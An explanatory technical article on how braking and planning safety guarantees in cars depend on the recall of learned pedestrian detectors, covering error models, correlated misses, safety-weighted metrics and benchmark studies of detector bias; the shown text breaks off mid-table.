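# Safety guarantees that depend on learned pedestrian detectors

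## What a safety rule takes for granted about its detector

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car without the driver when a collision is imminent. To brake for pedestrians, it depends on a detector, a trained model that marks objects in data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Twenty carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to put AEB on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A standard from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, goes further and requires AEB with pedestrian braking on all new light vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In November 2026 the agency proposed delaying the deadline from September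 2029 to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

A simple version of the rule in such a system might be to brake fully when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the distance left has shrunk to the car's stopping distance plus a small margin. An engineer can use school physics to check that the car will stop before reaching any pedestrian the detector reports early enough.

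If the detector does not report someone who is crossing, the rule has no distance to compare with the stopping distance, so it does not trigger braking. The car continues at full speed, even though its brakes work and its software is correct. "The car stops for pedestrians" is a conditional guarantee, meaning it holds only if stated assumptions are true. Here, the assumption is that the detector reports the pedestrian in time.

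### From the sensor to the brake

A camera or lidar records frames, often ten or more per second. In each frame, the detector draws a box around every object it finds and labels it, for example as "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path per object and estimates each object's speed and direction. The planner uses the resulting list of objects to compute how the car should move, and the brakes and steering carry out that plan.

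Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, treat this object list as the boundary between perception and planning. They distinguish state errors (a road user's listed speed is too low), classification errors (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist) and existence errors (a road user is missing from the list). A planner can often still slow down for a road user listed with the wrong speed or label, but it plans as if a missing road user were not there.

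If the detector misses a person who is visible in the camera image, the error can carry into every later step, because those steps work from the detector's output. The tracker offers some protection. In a case study in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), the tracker dropped a known object only after the detector had missed it in nine consecutive frames. This keeps brief misses from erasing a pedestrian who is already being tracked, but it doesn't help with one the detector has never reported. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds that one missed frame may delay braking only briefly, which harder braking can make up for, but a miss that persists as the car approaches can become impossible to compensate for.

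Mathematical proofs about planners still depend on the detector. Engineers can build a controller that provably obeys a formal specification, but Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) point out in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* that such proofs rely heavily on the assumption that perception is perfect. If the detector labels a pedestrian as another object, the controller responds in the way proven correct for that object, which may be wrong for a pedestrian.

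### Counting misses

The basic measure of a detector's reliability is recall, the share of real pedestrians that it reports. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that correspond to real pedestrians, so false alarms lower it. A detector that reports 90 of 100 pedestrians and also marks 10 lamp posts as people has a recall of 90%, a miss rate of 10% and a precision of 90%.

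A tester needs a rule for deciding when a report matches a real person. Human annotators usually draw a true box around each pedestrian, and the tester divides the area shared by the true and reported boxes by the total area they cover together. The usual criterion is that this overlap must reach 50%. A reported box of exactly the right size passes even if it sits a third of its width to one side, since the shared area is then two-thirds of a box and the total area four-thirds. A box around only the lower 45% of a person counts as a miss, though a car could brake in response to it. A perfect box that first appears when the car is two metres away counts as a success, though that may be too late to brake. Recall on a benchmark is therefore only an approximate measure of whether the detector reports people in time for the car to brake. To get a closer measure of safety, Salay and colleagues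 count only errors that could contribute to a particular hazard, such as failing to report the vehicle directly ahead.

Recall also depends on a setting that the developer chooses. A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, and discards boxes below a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it report more real pedestrians but also more objects mistaken for pedestrians, such as lamp posts, so recall generally rises as precision falls. These false reports can be dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind, a hazard that Czarnecki and Kuwajima include in their analysis. Badithela and colleagues modelled a car that must stop beside a sidewalk if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. Settings with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop when required, but less likely to drive on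 correctly past an object or an empty sidewalk. No setting was best for both requirements. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the threshold and the false reports that came with it.

Even with the threshold fixed, an average can be misleading about a slice, which is a subset of cases that share certain attributes, such as children at night. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

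| Slice | Real pedestrians | Reported | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 800 | 776 | 24 | 97% |
| Adults at night | 150 | 129 | 21 | 86% |
| Children by day | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Children at night | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 944 | 56 | 94.4% |

Overall recall is the average of the slice recalls, weighted by the number of people in each slice. Adults by day make up four-fifths of this test, so they largely determine it. If the detector missed all ten children at night instead of five, overall recall would fall from 94.4% to 93.9%, a change that a developer could easily mistake for noise.

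A rare slice of the test data can also dominate a risk estimate, either because the detector performs badly on it or because there are too few examples to show that it performs well. The second happened in real data from Salay and colleagues, who measured how often a lidar detector missed a car ahead. They split their test scenes into crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all others. Crowded scenes were 3.5% of the total but contributed almost nine-tenths of the final upper bound on dangerous runs of misses. The detector did no worse in them, missing the car in 4.5% of crowded frames and 5.2% of the rest. But there were only 67 crowded frames, so the researchers had to allow for a true miss rate as high as 11%.

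### Three forms of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a rule that limits what the vehicle may do. The simplest is the AEB trigger, which applies the brakes only when a collision is close. It assumes that the detector will report the person's approximate position while full braking can still prevent the collision.

A minimum safe distance works earlier, by keeping the car from getting into a position where it could not stop. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the distance must be at least

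$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the minimum braking it then applies, and $b_{\max}$ is the front car's maximum braking. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. When $v_f = 0$, the last term disappears, leaving the distance the rear car needs to stop short of something stationary in the lane.

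The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, it must start braking within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of $d_{\min}$ ensures that no collision happens in between, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. Meeting the $\rho$-second deadline depends on perception. The induction fails if the detector reports the obstacle too late, and the car never begins its response if the detector misses the obstacle entirely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that the car will cause no accidents from a planning perspective, and they handle sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and tests on recorded data.

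Robotics researchers often use a more general tool, the control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as the states of the system where a function $h$ is zero or positive. The controller may choose any command that keeps $h$ from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. Under some mathematical conditions, a system that starts in the safe set and follows this rule stays there.

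A car approaching a person who is standing still makes this concrete. Let $d$ be the distance, $v$ the speed, $b$ the car's full braking rate and $u$ the braking that the planner requests. The car needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, so a natural choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad v\left(1-\frac{u}{b}\right) \leq kh$$

where the inequality is the limit on how fast $h$ may fall and $k$ is a positive constant that the designer picks. Far from the person, $h$ is large and the planner may do as it likes. At the edge, $h$ is zero and the inequality leaves only $u \geq b$, full braking. In between, a safety filter changes the planner's command by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality.

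All of this needs $d$, and an unreported pedestrian has no $d$ and therefore no $h$, so the filter passes the planner's command through unchanged. More generally, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) observe in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the ordinary condition requires exact knowledge of the state. Their version tolerates errors up to a known limit by requiring a larger margin, and they tried it on a simulated Segway. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the requirements for a safety filter. Such bounds help when the reported position is half a metre off, but they do not obviously help when the detector misses a person and so estimates no position at all.

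*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder case, in which the number of objects is unknown. The method maintains a probability distribution over how many objects there are and where, and keeps the expected number in the danger zone below $\ln(1/(1-\tau))$, where $\tau$ is the risk that the designer accepts. For a risk of 1%, that is about 0.01 objects. In a test tank, an underwater robot with sonar used the method to keep clear of wooden laths and another robot. The method weakens the assumption about the detector but does not remove it, because it calculates the risk from its own distribution. If the sensor regularly misses one kind of object, the distribution can give too little weight to the places where those objects are, and the calculated risk will be too low.

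### Splitting the risk in two

A short piece of probability makes the common dependence exact. Take one encounter between a car and a pedestrian. Let $V$ be the event that the car violates its safety constraint with respect to the real pedestrian, and $T$ the event that detection is timely. Either $T$ happens or it does not, so

$$P(V) = P(V \mid T)\,P(T) + P(V \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T) \leq P(V \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)$$

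The inequality holds because no probability exceeds one. It means that the chance of a violation is at most the chance of a violation when detection is timely (the planning term) plus the chance that detection is not timely (the detection term).

A proof about the planner assumes that the pedestrian is on the list in time, so it bounds only the planning term. Even if the proof is flawless and that term is zero, when detection is timely in 98 of 100 encounters, the upper bound on the total collision risk is still 2%, and no further work on the planner will lower it. Actual collisions may be much rarer because some pedestrians step back and some drivers brake by themselves, but the proof doesn't cover these reactions.

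*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) contains a published form of this argument for robots that navigate among obstacles. Its planner never leaves the space that perception has marked as free, so the robot's violation rate can be no higher than the rate at which perception marks an obstacle as free space. The paper's statistical method bounds that rate for new environments of the same kind as those used for calibration. Other papers assume that the planning term is zero. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), the system always brakes once it registers an obstacle, so only perception is random. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes a perfect driving policy whenever detection is immediate. In its model, accidents were visibly more likely when perception failed with a probability of one in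 1,000 than one in 10,000. This is expected because the model includes few other sources of risk, whereas a real planner also makes mistakes.

The inequality also holds within each slice. If we assume that every report in the invented table is timely and the planner is perfect, the same proof for the same car gives a bound on violations of 5.6% over all pedestrians, 3% for adults by day and 50% for children at night.

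### Nothing has to be broken

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, was developed to deal with faults that stop a component from meeting its specification, such as a loose cable, a failed chip or a software bug. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, usually the camera works, the software runs as written, and the detector isn't good enough to recognize that person in that light. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call an inadequate detection rate a performance insufficiency, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

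A loose cable is a departure from a specification, and a self-test can check for it. A learned detector has no complete specification, because nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like. Hoss and colleagues describe this as a major obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to perception, since the standard rests on the implicit assumption that engineers can specify all functionality. The lack of a complete specification also limits warnings to the driver. According to Perez, the US regulator wants AEB systems to detect their own malfunctions and warn of them. Such a warning can tell the driver that the camera has failed. But if a working detector gives a child in a dark coat a score of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, it misses the child without any malfunction to warn about.

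## How a guarantee weakens as recall falls and speed rises

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame can still detect them in the next, typically a tenth of a second later. With a miss rate of 5% per frame, the car can fail to stop for far fewer or far more than 5% of pedestrians. The share depends on how the planner reacts to a single miss, how many frames the detector processes before it is too late to brake, and whether errors in successive frames are independent.

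### From a confusion matrix to a chance of stopping

Badithela and colleagues model a car on a 65-cell road beside a sidewalk. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting next to cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed, measured in cells per time step, can change by at most one per step.

At each step, the detector labels the sidewalk "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as true. If the label is "empty", the car increases its speed by one, unless it is already at its maximum. If the label is "object", the car reduces its speed by one, unless its speed is already one. If the label is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan that ends with a stop in cell 56.

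The detector enters the model through a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label in each true situation. One of the matrices in the paper is:

| Label given | Pedestrian there | Object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The next step turns this table into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A state here is the car's cell and speed, together with what is really on the sidewalk. The chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the sum of the chances of all labels $y$ that make the controller choose $s'$:

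$$\Pr(s, s') = \sum_{y \,:\, K(s,y)=s'} C(y, x)$$

where $K$ is the controller, $C$ the confusion matrix and $x$ the true situation. Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10 and a pedestrian is waiting. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both take it to cell 11 at speed 9, so that move has a chance of 12/15. The label "empty" takes it to cell 11 at speed 10, with a chance of 3/15.

Finally, a program called a model checker adds up the chances of all paths through the chain that satisfy the requirement. For the car that starts at speed 10, there is only one such path. Slowing by one at every step takes it $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ cells, exactly to cell 56, so a single "empty" label makes it overshoot. It needs "pedestrian" or "object" in each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" in the last, because "object" would leave it rolling at speed one. The chance of that is

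$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895$$

The paper prints this product as about 0.895, which is ten times too high. The car stops for the pedestrian in about 9% of runs. With the same detector, a car with a maximum speed of one stops in 10/15 of runs, or 67%, because it can stop within a single step and so needs only one correct label, just before cell 56.

Between these extremes, the chance of stopping generally falls as the initial speed rises, since a faster car has fewer steps to recover from an error. At the top of the range, however, a car starting at speed 10 does slightly better than one starting at 9, because wrong "object" labels also slow it down. A car that starts slowly is fairly safe even with a high maximum speed, because only several wrong "empty" labels in a row would speed it up much.

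Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector, using confusion matrices built from a chosen precision $p$ and recall $r$. In these matrices, the chance per step of labelling an empty sidewalk "pedestrian" is $\tfrac{r}{2}(\tfrac{1}{p}-1)$. In an invented example, if recall rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while precision drops from 0.95 to 0.60, that chance rises from about 2% to 32%. A car that starts faster is less likely to stop for a real pedestrian, but also less likely to stop for an empty sidewalk, because stopping takes a longer run of "pedestrian" labels.

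The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the pedestrian stands still, the sidewalk's location is known exactly, and recall is the same at 5 cells as at 50. It has no tracker to carry earlier detections forward. The chain also draws a new label at every step and treats errors as independent across steps.

### Fewer frames, and worse ones

A rough calculation in metres and seconds shows how strongly speed matters on a real road. The numbers are illustrative. A child is standing in the car's path, and the detector can first report the child at 50 m. The system takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², and the camera delivers 10 frames a second. At speed $v$, the car needs

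$$d_{\text{stop}} = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}$$

to stop, and the number of frames before it reaches that distance is $10\,(50 - d_{\text{stop}})/v$. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 m tall at distance $d$ appears $1{,}100/d$ pixels tall.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Frames before that point | Child's height in the image at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) | 14 m | 32 | 77 pixels |
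| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 24 m | 17 | 47 pixels |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 39 m | 5 | 29 pixels |

Going from 40 to 72 km/h cuts the number of useful frames by a factor of six, because the stopping distance takes up more of the 50 m and the car covers the rest faster. Above about 83 km/h there are no useful frames, so even a detector that reports the child at the first opportunity is too late to prevent the collision.

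Detection is also harder in the remaining frames. At 40 km/h the child's image grows from 22 to 77 pixels tall while there is still time to stop. At 72 km/h the child is only 22 to 29 pixels tall in every useful frame. The guarantee at that speed therefore depends on recall for small, distant figures, which a benchmark average may hardly reflect.

### Letting recall vary with distance

Later versions of the Markov model deal with part of this. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) used a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. They also tried counting a frame as correct if the detector reported at least one pedestrian in the band, since a planner that stops for a group doesn't need a count of the people in it.

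The researchers tested the camera detector YOLOv3 on nuScenes, a public collection of annotated city driving. Even with a maximum speed of one, the modelled car met its requirement only about 20% of the time. This is close to the detector's recall within 10 m, where it found 31 of 152 pedestrians. The test was hard for YOLOv3, which had been trained on a different dataset and had only one camera. When they varied recall artificially, the car's chance of meeting its requirement came close to 100% only with recall above 99%.

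A Caltech thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeated the analysis with a lidar detector called PointPillars. Its counts give a recall of 64% for pedestrians within 10 m, 66% from 11 to 20 m, 62% from 21 to 30 m and 60% from 31 to 40 m. The counts include no pedestrians beyond 40 m. The car doing 72 km/h in the example above gets almost all its useful frames from beyond that distance, so these figures are almost no evidence of whether it would stop.

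The chapter also found a flaw in the "at least one pedestrian" rule. Because lidar covers all directions, detecting someone behind the car could count as a success even if the detector missed someone in front. Dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car removed much of this error and lowered the calculated chance of stopping. A later journal version, *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, checked the calculated probabilities in simulation.

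*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to emergency braking and makes it more cautious by replacing each detection probability with a range. The range allows for limited test data and for changes in recall within a distance band.

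Cleaveland and colleagues checked the method on a simulated detector, so that they knew its true recall. It found an obstacle 50% of the time at 35 m and about 18% of the time at 50 m. The car started 50 m away at 20 m/s. The calculated range for the chance of avoiding a collision contained the true value at every band width they tried. When they left out the allowance for changes within a band, this held only for very narrow bands. But the simulated detector's result at each step was independent of its earlier results. The method makes the same assumption, since it lets recall depend on distance but not on how often the detector has already missed the same obstacle.

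### When the same person is missed every time

Successive frames show nearly the same scene. If a detector misses someone because of a dark coat, an unusual posture or a pushchair that hides their legs, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later.

Two hypothetical detectors show how much correlation between errors can matter. Both have an average recall of 95% per frame, and both get 10 frames in which to report a pedestrian. Detector A makes independent errors, so it misses a pedestrian in all 10 frames with a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$. Detector B has a recall of 99% per frame in 96% of encounters and never reports the pedestrian in the other 4%. Its average recall is $0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 0.95$, but it misses the pedestrian in all 10 frames in about 4% of encounters, roughly 400 billion times as often as Detector A. A benchmark that measures only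 per-frame recall would give the two detectors the same score.

In general, let $R$ be the detector's recall in a particular encounter, which varies from one encounter to the next. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all $n$ frames is

$$E\left[(1-R)^n\right] \geq \left(1 - E[R]\right)^n$$

A benchmark estimates the average recall, $E[R]$, and the independence assumption then gives the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the real risk, which depends on how recall varies across encounters. More frames reduce that risk, but not below the share of people whom the detector never reports.

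However, persistent misses are sometimes less harmful than independent ones. The car that started at speed 10 in the sidewalk model needed a correct or harmless label at every step. Suppose that every miss is an "empty" label. The probability that the car stops is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, with detector A and $0.96 \times 0.99^{10}$, or 87%, with detector B, because detector B's misses are concentrated in a few encounters. So assuming that misses are independent underestimates the safety of a planner that fails after one miss and overestimates the safety of a planner that needs only one detection.

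*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* suggests that adding a tracker would raise the low probabilities in the Markov studies, which is plausible because trackers bridge brief misses. But a tracker also brings the system closer to needing only one or a few detections to stop. If the calculation still assumed independent errors, it could then give a very high chance of stopping, higher than the system would achieve with detector B.

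*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) allows for correlation by using a deliberately cautious detection probability in its safety bound. That probability may have to be far below the measured recall. For 10 independent frames to give detector B's 4% risk, the assumed recall per frame would have to be 28% instead of 95%. For 32 frames, it would have to be 10%. No fixed reduction works at every speed, because the number of frames changes with speed. Counting the encounters in which the detector failed to report the person in time is more direct.

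### The cost of braking for nothing

A lower confidence threshold produces more false reports, and they add up quickly. At 10 frames a second, one false pedestrian per 10,000 frames means one about every 17 minutes. If the car braked hard for each of them, drivers would switch the system off.

One way to filter out false alarms that last only a frame or two is to require several reports before braking. This raises the chance of missing a pedestrian slightly at low speed and much more at high speed. Suppose that recall is 80% per frame and errors are independent. At 72 km/h, with five useful frames, a system that brakes on any single report has a 0.03% chance of missing the pedestrian. Requiring three reports raises this to 5.8%. At 40 km/h, with 32 frames, requiring three reports makes almost no difference.

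Waiting doesn't remove every false alarm, because false reports can persist just as misses can. A life-size picture of a person on the back of a van may look like a pedestrian in every frame. Waiting also doesn't help with detector B, which never reports some people.

### Putting the error inside the proof

Engineers can use the Markov models to calculate how often a finished controller fails. They can also design the controller for imperfect perception from the start, so that the proof of safety holds as long as the perception error stays within a stated bound. Three methods of this kind are measurement-robust control barrier functions, perception contracts and versions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that allow for uncertainty.

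The measurement-robust control barrier function of Dean and colleagues needs a limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the estimated state and the true one. Take the car approaching a person who is standing still. If the reported distance $\hat d$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the true distance is at least $\hat d - \varepsilon$. The safety filter can use that worst case:

$$v\left(1-\frac{u}{b}\right) \leq k\left(\hat d - \varepsilon - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

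Any braking command $u$ that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the original one, so the proof still holds. With an error limit of 1 m, the filter requires full braking 1 m earlier. In more complicated systems, the same idea applies to every uncertain part of the state, and the command must be safe for all states the error limit allows.

The detector gives no distance estimate $\hat d$ for a person it misses, so there is nothing to subtract the error margin $\varepsilon$ from. Treating the miss as a very large distance error would stop the car from moving even on an empty road. If the detector reported the nearest obstacle at 50 m, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 50 m to cover a missed person standing anywhere closer.

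A perception contract turns the error bound into a requirement on the detector. For each true situation, it specifies the outputs that the controller can handle, such as any distance within 1 m of the true one. Engineers then prove that the car is safe whenever the detector's output is among them. This approach applies assume-guarantee contracts, which *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines as pairs of assumptions and guarantees. A component fulfils its contract if it delivers the guarantees whenever its surroundings meet the assumptions. If engineers know what the whole system must achieve and what the controller can do, they can calculate what the detector has to deliver.

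An empty object list is not within 1 m of anything, so a miss breaks a contract about position. The contract can cover misses only if it mentions them, for example by allowing "no pedestrian" while the car is still far enough away, or by limiting how often the detector may give that answer. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* works out a contract of the latter sort for the sidewalk model. It requires the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$, where the distance $d$ runs from 1 to 10 units. The controller's analysis gives a success probability of at least $1.58r - 0.622$ for a recall $r$ of 0.6 or more. Combining the two gives the recall that the detector must reach:

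$$r \geq \max(0.6,\; 1.02 - 0.063d)$$

At a speed of one unit, the detector needs a recall of about 96%, and at five units about 71%. These figures are based on a weak system requirement, since at five units the system needs to succeed only about half the time. Even with perfect recall, the controller's formula guarantees a success probability of only $1.58 - 0.622 = 0.958$, so no detector could satisfy a contract that required 99%. The formula also comes from a Markov chain with independent errors, so a detector could meet the required recall on average and still never detect certain people.

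A version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that allows for uncertainty needs error limits on distance and speed, and it puts the worst values within them into the minimum-distance formula. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to start braking and doesn't speed up before then, and both cars can brake at 7 m/s². The minimum distance is then 10 m. If the front car's speed could be 2 m/s lower than measured and its distance 1 m shorter, the rear car must keep a measured distance of about 16.4 m.

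These error limits apply only to objects on the list. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, point out that if perception does not detect the vehicle ahead, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model cannot guarantee that the car will not hit it from behind. The model has a rule requiring caution where visibility is limited, which can make a car slow down beside a parked van that might hide a child. But the rule covers only areas the car has identified as hidden, so it does not help when the detector misses a child in plain view, because the car treats that stretch of road as visible and empty.

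To cover missed people, a proof needs a bound on how often the detector misses a person at the distances and in the conditions that matter. The free-space bound in *Perceive With Confidence* is of this type. Such a bound has to come from data because it can't be derived from the controller's equations.

### Weighting misses by danger

Some misses are much more dangerous than others, so several researchers have proposed measures that account for danger. The simplest, *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), ranks objects by collision risk and reports recall separately for each rank.

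Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, instead give each object a weight between 0 and 1. It combines three scores, for how close the object is now ($\kappa_d$), how close it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction ($\kappa_r$), and how soon that will happen ($\kappa_t$):

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

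Each score is $1 - x^2/Z^2$, where $x$ is the distance or time and $Z$ is a cut-off beyond which the score is zero. With cut-offs of 20 m, 20 m and 8 s, a car that is 10 m away and will pass within 5 m in 2 s gets a weight of 0.999, and a car that is 18 m away and receding gets 0.19. A detector that finds only one of the two has an ordinary recall of 50%, but its weighted recall is 84% if it finds the approaching car and 16% if it finds the receding one.

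False alarms also have weights, so a falsely detected car directly ahead lowers the weighted precision more than one far to the side. A detector therefore can't get a top score by reporting danger everywhere.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. The weighted ranking differed from the usual one in 1,425 combinations under the loosest rule for matching detections to real objects, and in 567 under the strictest. The detector that was best by the usual measure often lost first place, but the differences at the top were small. In one of the combinations that changed the ranking most, the new leader scored 0.7903 and the old one 0.7895. The comparison covered only cars, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change for pedestrians.

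Volk and colleagues propose a safety score that also accounts for the likely severity of a collision. They took one recorded street scene and increased the speeds in it to create a collision course. The detector found five of the nine objects (56% recall) and reported nothing false (100% precision). It still scored zero for safety, because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed. The score also falls the longer the detector takes to first report an object that has entered the danger zone, so it is one of the few measures that penalize a long run of misses more than the same number of scattered ones.

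Across a larger set of recordings, Faster-RCNN beat YOLOv3 by 0.64 to 0.51 on the usual summary of precision and recall, but its safety score was slightly lower, at 0.46 to YOLOv3's 0.48. The safety scale needs some caution, though. On a simulated country road, a detector that found 14% of the objects scored 0.79, which counts as "very good", because the object it usually missed was far away. The researchers chose the boundaries between the grades themselves, and no injury data support them. Volk and colleagues say that the score does not guarantee a vehicle's safety, and *EPSM* (2025), which covers a related measure that includes lane detection, gives the same warning.

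A weighted score is useful only if detectors that do well on it also cause fewer collisions. Until that is checked, the danger weights reflect only their designer's opinion about which misses matter. Schreier et al. (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran 16 detectors inside a complete driving system in the simulator CARLA to see which scores predicted good driving. Average precision, the most common measure, was a worse predictor than the standard nuScenes score, which also accounts for errors in position, size and speed. They also advised against relying only on the newer measures based on the planner's behaviour. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its own safety measure with collision rates in simulation.

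## Benchmark studies of who and what detectors miss

Since 2019, several research teams have tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some people more often than others. They take public street images in which pedestrians are already boxed, add labels such as "child" or "adult", run publicly available detectors, and compare the results for each group. Both studies that compared children with adults found that detectors miss children more often. The evidence for a skin-tone gap is much weaker than the press reported in 2023. Some of the largest differences are related to how people stand and which parts of their bodies are hidden.

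### Two studies from 2019

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern studied skin tone in BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. They compared people with lighter skin (types 1 to 3) and darker skin (types 4 to 6). In a first trial, the same annotator often labeled the same person differently on different occasions, largely because the pictures were so small. The researchers therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

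One study tested eight detectors trained on COCO, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and scored them by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. When predicted boxes had to overlap the labelled boxes by the usual 50%, the average scores were 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 75%, they were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which matters less for braking than missing them would.

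Wilson and colleagues then looked for causes. Leaving out partly hidden people widened the 75% gap slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. Daytime images showed a similar gap. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15. Giving darker-skinned people three times the weight in training raised their score from 53.5% to 58.3%, but also raised the score of lighter-skinned people from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap narrowed only a little. With just 100 darker-skinned people, chance could produce a gap of this size, and the researchers said they would need thousands more to confirm a small gap.

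Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to 589 pedestrians in the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of urban photographs. About 7% (roughly 41) were children. He compared the published results of 33 detectors, only two of which he classed as deep networks, the kind that now dominates. Twenty-seven of them, including all of the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. The average difference was 4 percentage points, or 7 among the 24 best. Twenty-four of the 33 detectors missed women more often than men, but the average difference was only 1 point and not statistically significant.

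The agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 33 were tested on the same 41 or so children. If a few of those children appeared in difficult photographs, most of the detectors would do worse on children for that reason alone. A convincing result required testing newer detectors on more children.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) used 8,311 images from three driving datasets, BDD100K, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. Two annotators labelled age and gender independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. This produced age labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children and gender labels for 16,070 people. For skin tone, the researchers reused Wilson and colleagues' labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K.

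Four of the eight detectors were general ones that find many kinds of object, and the other four were designed for pedestrians. These were the miss rates at the usual 50% overlap, in percent:

| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX (general) | 12.64 | 42.47 | 9.78 | 10.50 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.36 | 44.33 | 10.72 | 12.59 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
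| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.24 | 26.06 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
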